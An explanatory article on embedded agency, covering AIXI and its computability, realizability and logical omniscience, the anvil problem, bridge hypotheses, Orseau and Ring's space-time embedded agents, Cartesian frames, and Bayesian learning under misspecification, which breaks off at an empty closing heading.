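# Agents inside the world they model: realizability, embeddedness and Vingean uncertainty

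## Classical agent models and why they put the agent outside the world

Embedded agency is the study of how an agent can reason and choose well when it is part of the world it reasons about. An agent here is anything that takes in information and picks actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a robot or a trading program. Every real agent is part of its world. It obeys the same physics as its surroundings and is far smaller than they are, and other things in the world can copy, predict or damage it.

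Most of the mathematics of rational choice describes an agent that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call such an agent dualistic. An embedded agent is part of the environment it models and acts on, and is made of the same material.

The outside view is useful to theorists because it lets them prove theorems. Some of these theorems are very good, and it is hard to see what an embedded agent lacks without first understanding the assumptions behind them.

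### The loop, the prior and the choice

The usual starting point is reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes it as a loop. At each time step, the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far.

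The agent's policy is a function that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action. The environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next percept. In Leike's example, a robot's actions are motor movements and data packets sent to a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward might come from a human supervisor. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight so that an endless sum stays finite.

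The agent does not know which environment it faces. In the Bayesian version it begins with a set of possible worlds, the hypothesis class, and gives each of them a probability. These starting probabilities are its prior. When evidence *e* comes in, the agent revises the probability of each hypothesis *h* by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

A hypothesis gains probability if it made the evidence more likely than the class did on average, and loses probability if it made the evidence less likely. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by the agent's current probabilities.

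An agent can press a red or a blue button on a machine, and each press gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent knows that blue gives 1 with probability 0.5. Red gives 1 with probability 0.9 on one kind of machine and 0.1 on another, and the agent assigns probability 0.4 to the first kind and 0.6 to the second. The expected reward of red is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, so an agent with a single press chooses blue, whose expected reward is 0.5.

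With two presses, the better plan is to start with red. Red still pays less on average on the first press, but the agent can use the result to choose the second. It learns nothing from pressing blue, so if it starts with blue it presses blue again, for an expected total of 1.00. If it starts with red, it wins with probability 0.42, and by Bayes' rule the probability of the generous machine rises to 0.36/0.42, about 0.86. Red is then worth about 0.79, so the agent presses it again. If the first press pays nothing, the probability of the generous machine falls to 0.04/0.58, about 0.07, and the agent switches to blue. The expected total for this plan is 0.42 + 0.42 × 0.79 + 0.58 × 0.5, or about 1.04.

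### AIXI

The agent with the buttons had two worlds in its class. An agent that is supposed to cope with anything needs a larger class, and the class for AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, contains every world that a computer could simulate. A program is a finite string of instructions that a machine can carry out step by step, and something is computable if a program can work it out to any desired precision in finite time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* starts from ordinary decision theory, which needs the true probabilities of the environment, and replaces those unknown probabilities with a universal prior over computable worlds.

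Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the result on one line, for an agent that has a lifetime of *m* steps and is now at step *k*:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and *q* is a program that might be the world. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, print exactly the observations and rewards *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ. Some of those observations and rewards have already occurred, and the agent learns only by eliminating every program that contradicts them. Each surviving program has weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so a program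 ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much.

The term in square brackets is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating maxima and sums to its left represent planning. Each sum averages over the percepts the agent might receive, and each maximum picks the best action given what the agent will have seen by then, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's. The "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan. The whole formula extends the two-button calculation from two machines to all programs, and from two presses to a lifetime.

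The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's work of the 1960s. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains them by imagining that *U* runs a random program, with each bit chosen by a coin toss. A particular program of ℓ bits has probability 2 to the power −ℓ, and the Solomonoff prior of a string of observations is the probability that a random program prints it. Simple worlds get most of the probability, but every computable world gets some. The class also includes worlds with real randomness, since a program can use the remaining coin tosses as noise.

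AIXI is not computable, even though every world in its class is. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that this is because no procedure can determine in general whether a given program will halt. Computing the last sum requires knowing which programs print the right string, but some programs run forever without printing anything more, and there is no general way to tell these from programs that are merely slow.

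In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined how uncomputable AIXI is. Some uncomputable things are still limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually comes as close as one likes to the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has. The original form of AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit computable, partly because of ties between actions. When two actions are equally good, either will do, but finding out that they are exactly equal can take forever. A version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, and that uses a repaired definition of long-run value, is limit computable.

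The gap between the agent and its worlds matters more here than the computation needed to run the agent. Leike points out that this gap places AIXI above its environment and means the environment cannot contain other AIXIs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the environment cannot contain AIXI itself either, because AIXI's class includes only computable worlds and a world with AIXI running in it is not computable. Leike defends the assumption that the physical world is computable by arguing that a finite region with finite energy holds only a finite amount of information. That is a decent argument for a world of people and robots, but it cannot cover a world that contains AIXI.

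### What the outside position buys

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the dualistic agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on his screen and affects it only through his controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might be. He can be unsure only about which game he is playing, and he never has to think about himself.

Because the player is outside the game, outcomes are a function of his actions. The game has a definite response to every sequence of button presses, including those he will never make, so there is always a fact about what would have happened had he pressed another button. The best action is the one with the highest value of that function. Leike's formalism expresses the separation between agent and environment by writing the probability of a history as a product of factors from the policy and factors from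 the environment. One can therefore replace the policy without changing the environment.

Alexei can also keep every possible world in mind, which amounts to two assumptions. Realizability is the assumption that the agent's hypothesis class includes the true world and gives it a probability above zero. Logical omniscience is the assumption that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Bayes' rule requires logical omniscience because it uses P(*e* | *h*), the exact probability that each hypothesis gives to the evidence. Suppose one hypothesis is that the machine will pay out if the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is even. A logically omniscient agent knows what that hypothesis predicts, but any other agent can watch the machine pay out without knowing whether to raise or lower the hypothesis's probability.

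One of these assumptions can hold without the other. As MIRI observes, an agent smaller than its world might have the right hypothesis, because it knows the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, but work out only roughly what follows from them.

Alexei also never changes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI's policy as fixed in the same way. AIXI's actions depend on its percepts, but nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the rule by which it chooses them. Leike adds that if the agent discounts each future reward consistently, its original plan will still be its best plan when the time comes to carry it out. The agent therefore has no reason to distrust its later self and doesn't need a model of itself. Such a model would also be awkward to have, because a fully detailed one would have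 to be as big as the agent.

The classical guarantees draw on these conveniences to different degrees.

| Guarantee | What it takes from the outside position |
|---|---|
| Measured against any one hypothesis, a Bayesian predictor's total loss has a fixed ceiling (MIRI) | The predictor holds every hypothesis and knows exactly what each predicts. None of them has to be true. |
| Solomonoff's method converges on the truth. If a predictor that knew the truth would make *E* errors, it makes at most *E* plus a term of the order of √*E* (Leike and Hutter) | Logical omniscience and realizability: the data come from a computable source. |
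| A Bayesian agent comes to estimate correctly the reward that its own policy earns (Leike) | Logical omniscience and realizability, a world that is a function of actions, and a policy that the world cannot alter. |
| Thompson sampling, which picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while and then picks again, approaches the best possible reward (Leike) | The same. |
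| No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable worlds with the Solomonoff weights (Genewein and colleagues) | Logical omniscience, a world that is a function of actions, and a fixed policy. The true world counts only as one term in the average. |

The predictor's loss is bounded because the probability it assigns to any run of evidence is at least the hypothesis's prior weight times the probability the hypothesis assigned to that evidence. If the hypothesis began with weight 1/1,024, the predictor can never fall more than ten bits behind it, where each bit is a factor of two in the probability assigned to what actually happened. This bound doesn't depend on realizability, so it is the guarantee most likely to hold when the agent is part of the world it models. But it covers only prediction, and does little to show whether the agent's picture of the world is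 right.

The guarantees about action are weaker than they look, even for Alexei. Suppose the button machine is generous, but the first few presses of red happen to pay nothing. If the agent discounts later rewards at a steady rate, it can soon consider the generous machine so unlikely that another press of red no longer seems worthwhile. From then on the agent presses blue, expects 0.5 and gets 0.5. It has correctly learned the value of its own policy, as the theorem guarantees, but it will never find out that red pays 0.9. Leike likewise notes that convergence covers only the actions an agent takes, so the agent may still be wrong about the others.

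AIXI's own optimality guarantees are weaker still. It does best on average under its own prior, but as MIRI remarks, this is essentially its definition. Hutter also cited its Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. They also showed that an unlucky choice of the universal machine *U*, which fixes the length of every program and therefore the prior, can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Under one such prior in Leike's thesis, the agent follows a bad policy for as long as that policy brings in some reward. Placing the agent outside the world therefore gives an excellent theory of prediction and a clear definition of what it would mean to choose well, but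 does not by itself ensure good choices.

### Emmy, who lives in her world

Leike grants that the dualistic model is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but says it is often false elsewhere because real agents are inside the environment, which also computes them. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this case with Emmy, a robot who is part of the world she wants to improve. They name four ways her situation differs from Alexei's.

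Emmy has no well-defined channels for input and output. Alexei can try things on his game and see what happens, but Emmy is part of the world she acts on, or in their phrase, "the universe poking itself". Her action is itself a fact about the world, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. She also affects the world in ways other than through her actions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), who call dualistic agents "decoupled", stress in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that other agents form beliefs about an agent in order to predict it. To model them accurately, the agent has to take account of their model of it.

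Emmy is also smaller than her environment. She cannot store even one exact and complete description of the world, let alone all the possible ones, so realizability fails. She cannot work out everything her beliefs imply, so logical omniscience fails too. More of the theorems survive these failures than one might expect.

Emmy can reason about herself and improve herself, whereas Alexei's thinking happens outside the game, which cannot affect it. Before Emmy changes how she thinks, she would like to know that the result will still pursue her goals, although she may be unable to foresee what a more capable version of herself would do.

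Emmy is also made of the same kind of parts as everything else in her world. Those parts can fail, be altered or work against each other. For example, if she sets up a subprocess to earn money for some larger purpose, she then has a part that pursues only money.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these as four separate problems. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts. A world much larger than she is has room for copies of her, and then it is no longer obvious where her output channel ends, because one copy's decision is evidence about another's.

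### The reply to "it is only an idealization"

One objection is that these problems don't matter because nobody meant AIXI as a blueprint. Leike calls it a descriptive model rather than a prescriptive one. Hutter reports that its scaled-down approximations have learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker from scratch, and Leike says that neural networks easily outperform them. Physicists ignore friction and still build things that work, so an uncomputable agent might be a good guide to computable ones.

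MIRI accepts most of this. In its reply, it imagines a programmer who complains that a theorist's model would take far too long to run, and a theorist who answers that the model is meant to help us understand something that also matters for programs we would run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist. They object to AIXI because it leaves out problems that are different in kind from those it solves. We can learn from AIXI about the part of real agency that consists of roughly Bayesian updating over a roughly adequate set of hypotheses, and a faster computer brings a machine closer to AIXI in that respect. But more speed won't help it decide how to weigh an action it can already prove it will not take, or whether to trust its own successor, because those questions never arise for AIXI and so there is no AIXI answer to approximate.

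People who accept this description still disagree about how much it matters. *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, a LessWrong post defending the theory, concedes that AIXI is a dualist and that this is unrealistic for a machine built inside our universe. Its author nevertheless expects that an "embarrassingly small modification" might be enough, partly because humans got by for thousands of years as dualists about their own minds, and the usual training of large language models does nothing about embeddedness either. These precedents show that an agent can do well with a false picture of itself, but Demski and Garrabrant are asking for a theory of why it does well and when it will stop. The post's case for a small repair rests more heavily on two lines of research, reflective oracles and Self-AIXI, both of which allow the agent to have hypotheses about its own behaviour.

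## Writing the agent into the world it models

A formal world is a set of states and a rule that takes each state to the next. To put an agent inside one, a theorist has to treat some part of it as the agent. The mildest proposal changes AIXI only by letting it predict its own actions. The most drastic drops actions and observations and keeps a string of bits that the world rewrites at every step. Each proposal loses something that made the dualistic theory work.

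### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take actions as input and output percepts, so they don't predict what AIXI will do. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the most direct change, an agent they call joint AIXI, whose hypotheses output the entire history of alternating actions and percepts. A single program must then account for both, just as the same physical laws account for a person's movements and what she sees.

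With this change, each of the agent's actions becomes evidence about which world it is in, because a program that predicted its past actions gains weight over one that did not. The change also breaks realizability. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so the process that generates the history is outside the class. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything useful about the actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

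In Wyeth and Hutter's simple test world, the agent outputs a bit and receives a reward equal to that bit. If the actions are 0, 1, 1, 0, the history is 00111100, and a person would see the pattern within a few steps. Building on an earlier theorem about universal prediction, they proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this pattern. The probability it gives to the correct reward falls short of 1 by a fixed margin again and again, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because the copying world is one of its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards can never fall below that hypothesis's prior weight.

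The failure comes from a peculiarity of the universal prior. Its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing, and the missing part is the probability that the history ends. Normalization divides each probability by the total:

$$\hat{\xi}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{x}\xi(x \mid x_{<t})}$$

Suppose that after action 1 the agent gives probability 0.6 to reward 1, 0.001 to reward 0 and the remaining 0.399 to the end of the history. After normalization, reward 1 has probability 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with this repair, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic computable world, whatever the actions. So on the bad sequences, the unrepaired agent kept expecting the history to end rather than coming to expect the wrong reward. The theorem gives no bound on how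 long learning takes. Whether it extends to worlds with randomness is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think the answer is probably no.

In a working agent, joint AIXI picks the actions rather than an adversary, and its policy may never produce a bad sequence. The bad sequences are all uncomputable, which would rule them out for a computable agent, but joint AIXI is uncomputable too. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether it would behave well in reasonable worlds. They also describe a variant that scores each program only on how well it predicted the percepts, even though the program also predicts actions. This variant's probabilities for percepts are never lower than ordinary AIXI's by more than a constant factor, so the copying world cannot make it fail.

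### The anvil problem

Joint AIXI predicts its actions as a string of symbols, but it has no representation of the machine that computes them. Normalization makes this slightly worse by removing the probability that the history ends, which is the closest thing in this formalism to the agent's death.

Fox's *Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 warning that AIXI and its computable approximation would sooner or later crush themselves with an anvil out of curiosity, since neither can represent the possibility that an outside event could change its own computations. The problem comes from the planning formula, which assumes that the agent will still be there to make every future choice. When AIXI considers dropping the anvil, the formula goes on choosing actions for the steps after the impact.

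Some of AIXI's programs predict zero reward forever after the impact, and an agent that believed them would leave the anvil alone. But AIXI learns by eliminating programs that contradict its percepts, and an agent that has never been crushed has no direct evidence about being crushed. One remedy is to connect damage sensors to the reward, so that small injuries teach the agent to avoid larger ones. Humans got by as dualists about their own minds partly because pain teaches them in this way, and people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly.

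Fox also mentions a proposal to redefine what AIXI does after actions it would not have chosen. Suppose engineers tamper harmlessly with a robot's hardware, so that its arm moves left when AIXI chose right. Under the usual definition, AIXI continues from the recorded history even if it would not have chosen the actions in it, and it learns nothing about itself. Under the revised definition, it recalculates what it would have chosen at every past step, while its camera shows what the arm did. It can then learn which physical events corrupt its actions and infer that a falling anvil would corrupt all of them permanently. This is a plausible treatment of damage, although the agent still cannot represent its choices as the product of a physical machine. It is an open question whether such an agent would also understand the benefits of faster hardware.

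The physical effects of thinking can cause trouble even when nothing damages the agent. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. The agent can easily take one prize, or it can do a very long computation to work out how to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys every prize if the agent gets too hot. The long computation heats the agent, so an agent that works out how to crack the box gets nothing, while one that had the answer stored in advance could take the same action and get all ten. The reward depends on how the agent computes its action, and a model in which the agent affects the world only through its outputs leaves that out.

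### From sensations to physics

An agent that does picture itself as a physical thing has to connect its hypotheses, which are about atoms or cells, to its data, which are pixels and colours. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this connection a bridge hypothesis. Solomonoff's programs contain bridges too, but they are hidden. A program that simulates a physical world also needs code that finds the agent's percepts in that world and prints them.

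*Building Phenomenological Bridges* illustrates the idea with Cai, an agent that believes it is the black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid. Every tile is black, white or grey. Cai receives colours in groups of four, such as cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta, and assumes they show the tiles to its south, west, north and east. One hypothesis translates black as cyan, white as yellow and grey as magenta in every direction. To fit the data, it needs a rule that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, plus several exceptions, such as a white tile that turns black when it has a white tile on one side and a grey one on the other. A rival hypothesis needs only the swapping rule, because it adds a quirk in Cai's senses that makes a grey tile to the north look black.

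Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen but predict different futures, so an agent has to weigh the simplicity of the physics against the simplicity of the bridge. If it doesn't penalize complicated bridges, it could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If it accepts only trivial bridges, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations.

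Designers cannot reliably avoid the problem by giving the agent one fixed translation, because they are not certain how its percepts arise from physics, and the translation would become false when someone replaced a camera. Bridges to the agent's own hardware are also useful. An agent that senses how much memory it is using can learn something about the machine it runs on, and a bridge that links some physical states to no experience at all would let it represent what the anvil would do to it. The follow-up post *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* nevertheless calls bridge hypotheses extremely awkward. They permanently separate two kinds of hypothesis, which makes it easy to penalize complexity in one kind too heavily. A bridging scheme that suits one kind of brain may also fail to predict the agent's experience after it expands onto new hardware.

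### Bits on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) starts from the world, whereas bridge hypotheses start from the agent's experience and work outward. Orseau and Ring first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, while an outside machine with unlimited computing power still ran the code. At each step, the agent's current program outputs a candidate for the next program, and the environment may keep, alter or erase it. The agent needs no separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read and write the agent's memory.

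No agent can do as well as every other agent in every world, because for any agent there is an environment that checks for that agent's code, gives it a reward of 0 forever and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

Orseau and Ring then let the environment run the code too. The agent becomes a string of bits on one of the world's own tapes, and the laws of the world rewrite it along with everything else. If π*ₜ* stands for the agent's bits at time *t*, they define the best agent as follows:

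$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})]$$

Here ρ is the probability of each next state of the bits, given all the earlier states. The function *u* scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and γ*ₜ* determines how much step *t* counts. The limit *l* is the maximum length of the initial program in bits. AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every future step, but this one takes a single maximum, over initial programs, and after that only averages over what the world might do to the bits. Orseau and Ring accept that on this view only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice, and they add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

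Their example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and all change by one fixed rule. A designer fills in a small square of cells, which scores 1 for every step that a certain pattern in it, the agent's "heart", stays intact. Small travelling patterns called gliders can arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and a large enough square might survive by detecting and avoiding gliders. The agent doesn't have to contain a statement of this goal. It may also drift away from its original cells, and after a few steps the formalism no longer marks the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid.

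The anvil needs no special treatment here, because an initial program that lets the anvil crush it gets a low score. Orseau and Ring handle self-reference the same way. They score every initial program without specifying how an agent should reason about itself, and the highest-scoring program reasons about itself to whatever extent is useful in its world.

The usual objection is that this defines the problem without helping to solve it. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Almost everything depends on ρ, and Orseau and Ring say that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Soares points out that someone has to supply a ρ that already expresses our beliefs about the world, so the framework explains little about how an agent inside the world could form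 such beliefs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that the framework gives no rule for computing ρ because it makes no assumption about what the agent observes. The definition also moves the dualism from the agent to its designer. Demski and Garrabrant object that it relies on a kind of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and then places an agent in it.

### An automaton with a boundary

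*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) also places the agent in a world like the Game of Life, but keeps a boundary around the agent. The big world hypothesis, taken from Javed and Sutton, says that the world is bigger than the agent. An agent may then lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, in which case it does better to keep adapting. Earlier researchers had modelled this limited capacity by capping an agent's memory or computation by hand. Lewandowski and colleagues wanted a limit that follows from the agent being part of the world.

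Their worlds are universal, meaning they can run any program, and local, meaning each cell changes according to a few cells near it, by the same rule everywhere. In the Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Predicting a cell one step ahead therefore requires knowing the cell and its eight neighbours, and predicting it two steps ahead requires knowing the cell and the 24 cells around it, because each neighbour's next state depends on its own neighbours. Lewandowski and colleagues call these surrounding cells the boundary, which usually grows with the number of steps.

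To place an agent in such a world, Lewandowski and colleagues choose a finite set of cells as its memory and other cells as its inputs and outputs. One rule updates the memory from the inputs and the old memory, and another produces the outputs. If the input cells are exactly the boundary of the memory for some number of steps, anything that affects the memory in that time has to pass through the inputs. They prove that in this case the region behaves just like the agent in the reinforcement learning loop, as a policy with a memory that acts on a world it sees only in part, so the dualist's picture correctly describes one region of a single world.

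The construction is limited to agents that stay on a fixed set of cells, whereas Orseau and Ring's agent can move. Drawing a boundary around a region also does not show that the region contains anything we would want to call an agent, since every finite region of such a world has a boundary.

Finite memory limits every agent of this kind. An agent with ten two-valued cells has 1,024 possible states, so if its input stays constant, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself forever. It cannot produce a pattern with a longer period, although the world around it can. Adding cells raises this limit but doesn't remove it. The agent also needs some minimum number of cells, so it cannot sense or act on the world at the finest scale, and one of its steps may take several steps of the world. Lewandowski and colleagues use the Game of Life to show that worlds of this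 kind exist, not to suggest building an agent in it.

#### Interactivity

They also propose a measure of how well such an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity:

$$I_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1})$$

Here *b* is the agent's behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In the second term, the program also receives the agent's past behaviour. Interactivity is high when the next *T* steps are hard to describe from scratch but easy to describe given the past. An agent that always outputs 0 scores close to zero. So does one that outputs coin tosses, because its past doesn't help predict them. An agent that has stored 1,000 random bits from its inputs and now outputs them scores about 1,000, and needs about 1,000 bits of memory to do so.

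Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach lies between a fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, give or take a constant. Their proof of the upper limit treats the agent's behaviour as generated by the agent, but that behaviour includes inputs, which a complicated world could supply. The limit is therefore most secure for an agent that observes only its own actions, which is the case they tested. They describe the claim that interactivity measures adaptability as speculative.

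Because no program can compute *K* in general, the experiment uses prediction errors instead. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent's only input is its previous action. A linear predictor learns to forecast a weighted sum of future actions. At every step, the policy simulates its next ten actions, and two copies of the predictor forecast them. One copy stays frozen, while the other keeps learning during the simulation. The score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. The training procedure adjusts the policy slightly to raise the score, and then the agent takes one real action and updates its predictor. The score is zero if the predictor stops learning, because the two copies are then identical. It also falls if the policy stops changing, since the predictor can then learn to forecast its actions.

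The experiment compared two kinds of policy, each a network of at most four layers. Deep linear networks only compute weighted sums of their inputs. ReLU networks also set negative values to zero between layers, which lets them represent many more functions. The ReLU networks' score collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. The linear networks kept their score up by producing a slowly changing wave, which a frozen predictor can follow for a short stretch and a learning predictor for longer. Wider linear networks did slightly better, and deeper ones did much better but with larger swings.

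The simpler networks may have done better partly because of how the experiment was set up, so the result does not show that they are better suited to big worlds. Training works backwards through ten steps of up to four layers each, in effect up to 40 layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability may explain part of the difference. The predictor was linear, which may also have favoured linear policies. Because the agent had no outside world to deal with, the experiment tests whether a network can keep learning from itself, not the account of how an agent is embedded.

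### Several boundaries through one world

Choosing different cells gives a different agent in the same world. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, introduced in 2020, make this choice explicit. A frame consists of a set of ways the agent could be, a set of ways the environment could be, and a table showing which world results from each combination.

Suppose a heater is either on or off, and the night is either cold or mild, so that there are four possible worlds. One frame treats the heater's switch as the agent:

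| | Cold night | Mild night |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on | heater on, cold | heater on, mild |
| Switch off | heater off, cold | heater off, mild |

Another treats the wiring of a thermostat as the agent:

| | Cold night | Mild night |
|---|---|---|
| Normal wiring | heater on, cold | heater off, mild |
| Reversed wiring | heater off, cold | heater on, mild |

Both tables contain the same four worlds. In the frame with the switch, the agent can ensure that the heater is on but not that it suits the weather. In the frame with the wiring, the reverse is true. Exchanging the rows and columns of either table gives another frame, with the weather as the agent and the heater as its environment. The four worlds give no reason to prefer one division into agent and environment over the others.

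What an agent can observe also depends on the frame. In Garrabrant's definition, an agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing one when the fact is true and the other when it is false. Neither agent above observes the weather. An agent with all four rows would, because it could choose any response to a cold night and any response to a mild one. The definition also implies that no agent can both observe and control the same fact, because an agent that did both could make the fact false whenever it was true and true whenever it was false.

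So what a robot like Emmy can see and do depends on whether she counts her program, her whole body or all her copies as herself. But a frame begins with a list of possible worlds and a list of options. It includes no beliefs or limits on computation, so we can use it to compare boundaries that someone has already drawn, but not to explain how a learner could find one.

### Whether an agent can fit inside its own head

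However a theorist draws the boundary, the agent has to model a world that includes itself. Demski and Garrabrant argue that it cannot model that world in every detail, because its model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent.

A counting argument shows that no agent can have a memory that always reflects the exact state of a finite world containing that memory and anything else. A memory of *m* bits has 2*ᵐ* possible states, and a world of *n* bits has 2*ⁿ*. Because the world contains more than the memory, *n* is greater than *m*, so at least two states of the world must correspond to the same state of the memory. With two bits of memory in a world of three bits, for example, four memory states have to cover eight world states.

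Despite that firm limit on tracking the world, an agent can still have a complete and true description of it. The rule of the Game of Life takes two sentences to write down, and a handful of live cells can start a pattern that grows forever. An agent in that pattern could store the rule and the starting cells, and would then have the right hypothesis about everything that happens there, including its own thoughts. Like the agent MIRI described, it would still be unable to work out most of what follows from them. This is consistent with the counting argument, which shows only that the agent cannot have a separate description for every world it might be in.

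A complete self-model also seems to lead to a regress, because it would have to include a model of itself, which would have to include another, and so on. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* concludes from this that no agent can represent itself completely. Programs that print their own text show how to avoid the regress. An English version is the instruction: `Print the following twice, the second time in quotes: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotes:"`. Anyone who follows it prints the whole instruction. The same text is used once as an instruction and once as data, so a finite program can reconstruct all of itself without containing endless copies. Likewise, an agent can have a true model of a world that contains a program equivalent to itself, even if it has not yet worked out that the two are equivalent.

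Another reply is that a part need not be smaller than the whole. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, and some fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves. These examples refute the general claim that a part cannot mirror the whole, but they depend on infinite detail, so they don't help a machine with finite memory.

The limit on computation is much harder to escape. Soares imagines a predictor that, on each turn, considers every program below a certain length and runs each for at most *t* steps. If it runs all programs shorter than 20 bits for up to 1,000 steps each, it may take about a billion steps per turn. A program that simulates a world containing the predictor has to carry out those steps too, so it needs far more than the 1,000 steps allowed. The predictor therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. Raising the step limit doesn't help, because the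 predictor then takes more steps too, so no program within the new limit can fully simulate its world either.

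## Learning when none of the agent's hypotheses is true

An agent that is smaller than its world, or that has no hypothesis containing a machine like itself, will usually hold only false hypotheses. Statisticians have long experience with this problem, because their models are nearly always false too. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. Jewson notes that more data reduces the influence of a poorly chosen prior but generally does not fix misspecification. Such an agent can still apply Bayes' rule, and some of the results are useful.

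### The guarantee that survives

Log loss scores a forecaster by the probability it gave to what happened. If that probability was *p*, the loss is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three. The losses on successive observations add up to −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence, because that probability is the product of the probabilities it gave at each step.

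A Bayesian agent's probability for a sequence is an average over its hypotheses, weighted by the prior. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term:

$$P(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(x_{1:n} \mid h') \;\geq\; P(h)\,P(x_{1:n} \mid h)$$

Taking −log₂ of both ends reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2 P(x_{1:n}) \;\leq\; -\log_2 P(x_{1:n} \mid h) + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(h)}$$

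The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis *h* by at most −log₂ of *h*'s prior probability, which is 3 bits for a prior of 1/8. The true world does not appear in the derivation. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that we shouldn't describe AIXI as assuming that the world is computable. For each computable predictor, AIXI's total loss exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant, whatever the world is like.

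But the bound only compares the agent with its own hypotheses, so if they all predict badly, the agent may too. Demski and Garrabrant list several things that can go wrong without realizability. The agent's beliefs can oscillate forever. Its probabilities may be uncalibrated, so that events it considers 70% likely don't happen 70% of the time. It may also badly misjudge averages, hidden quantities and what causes what.

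### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

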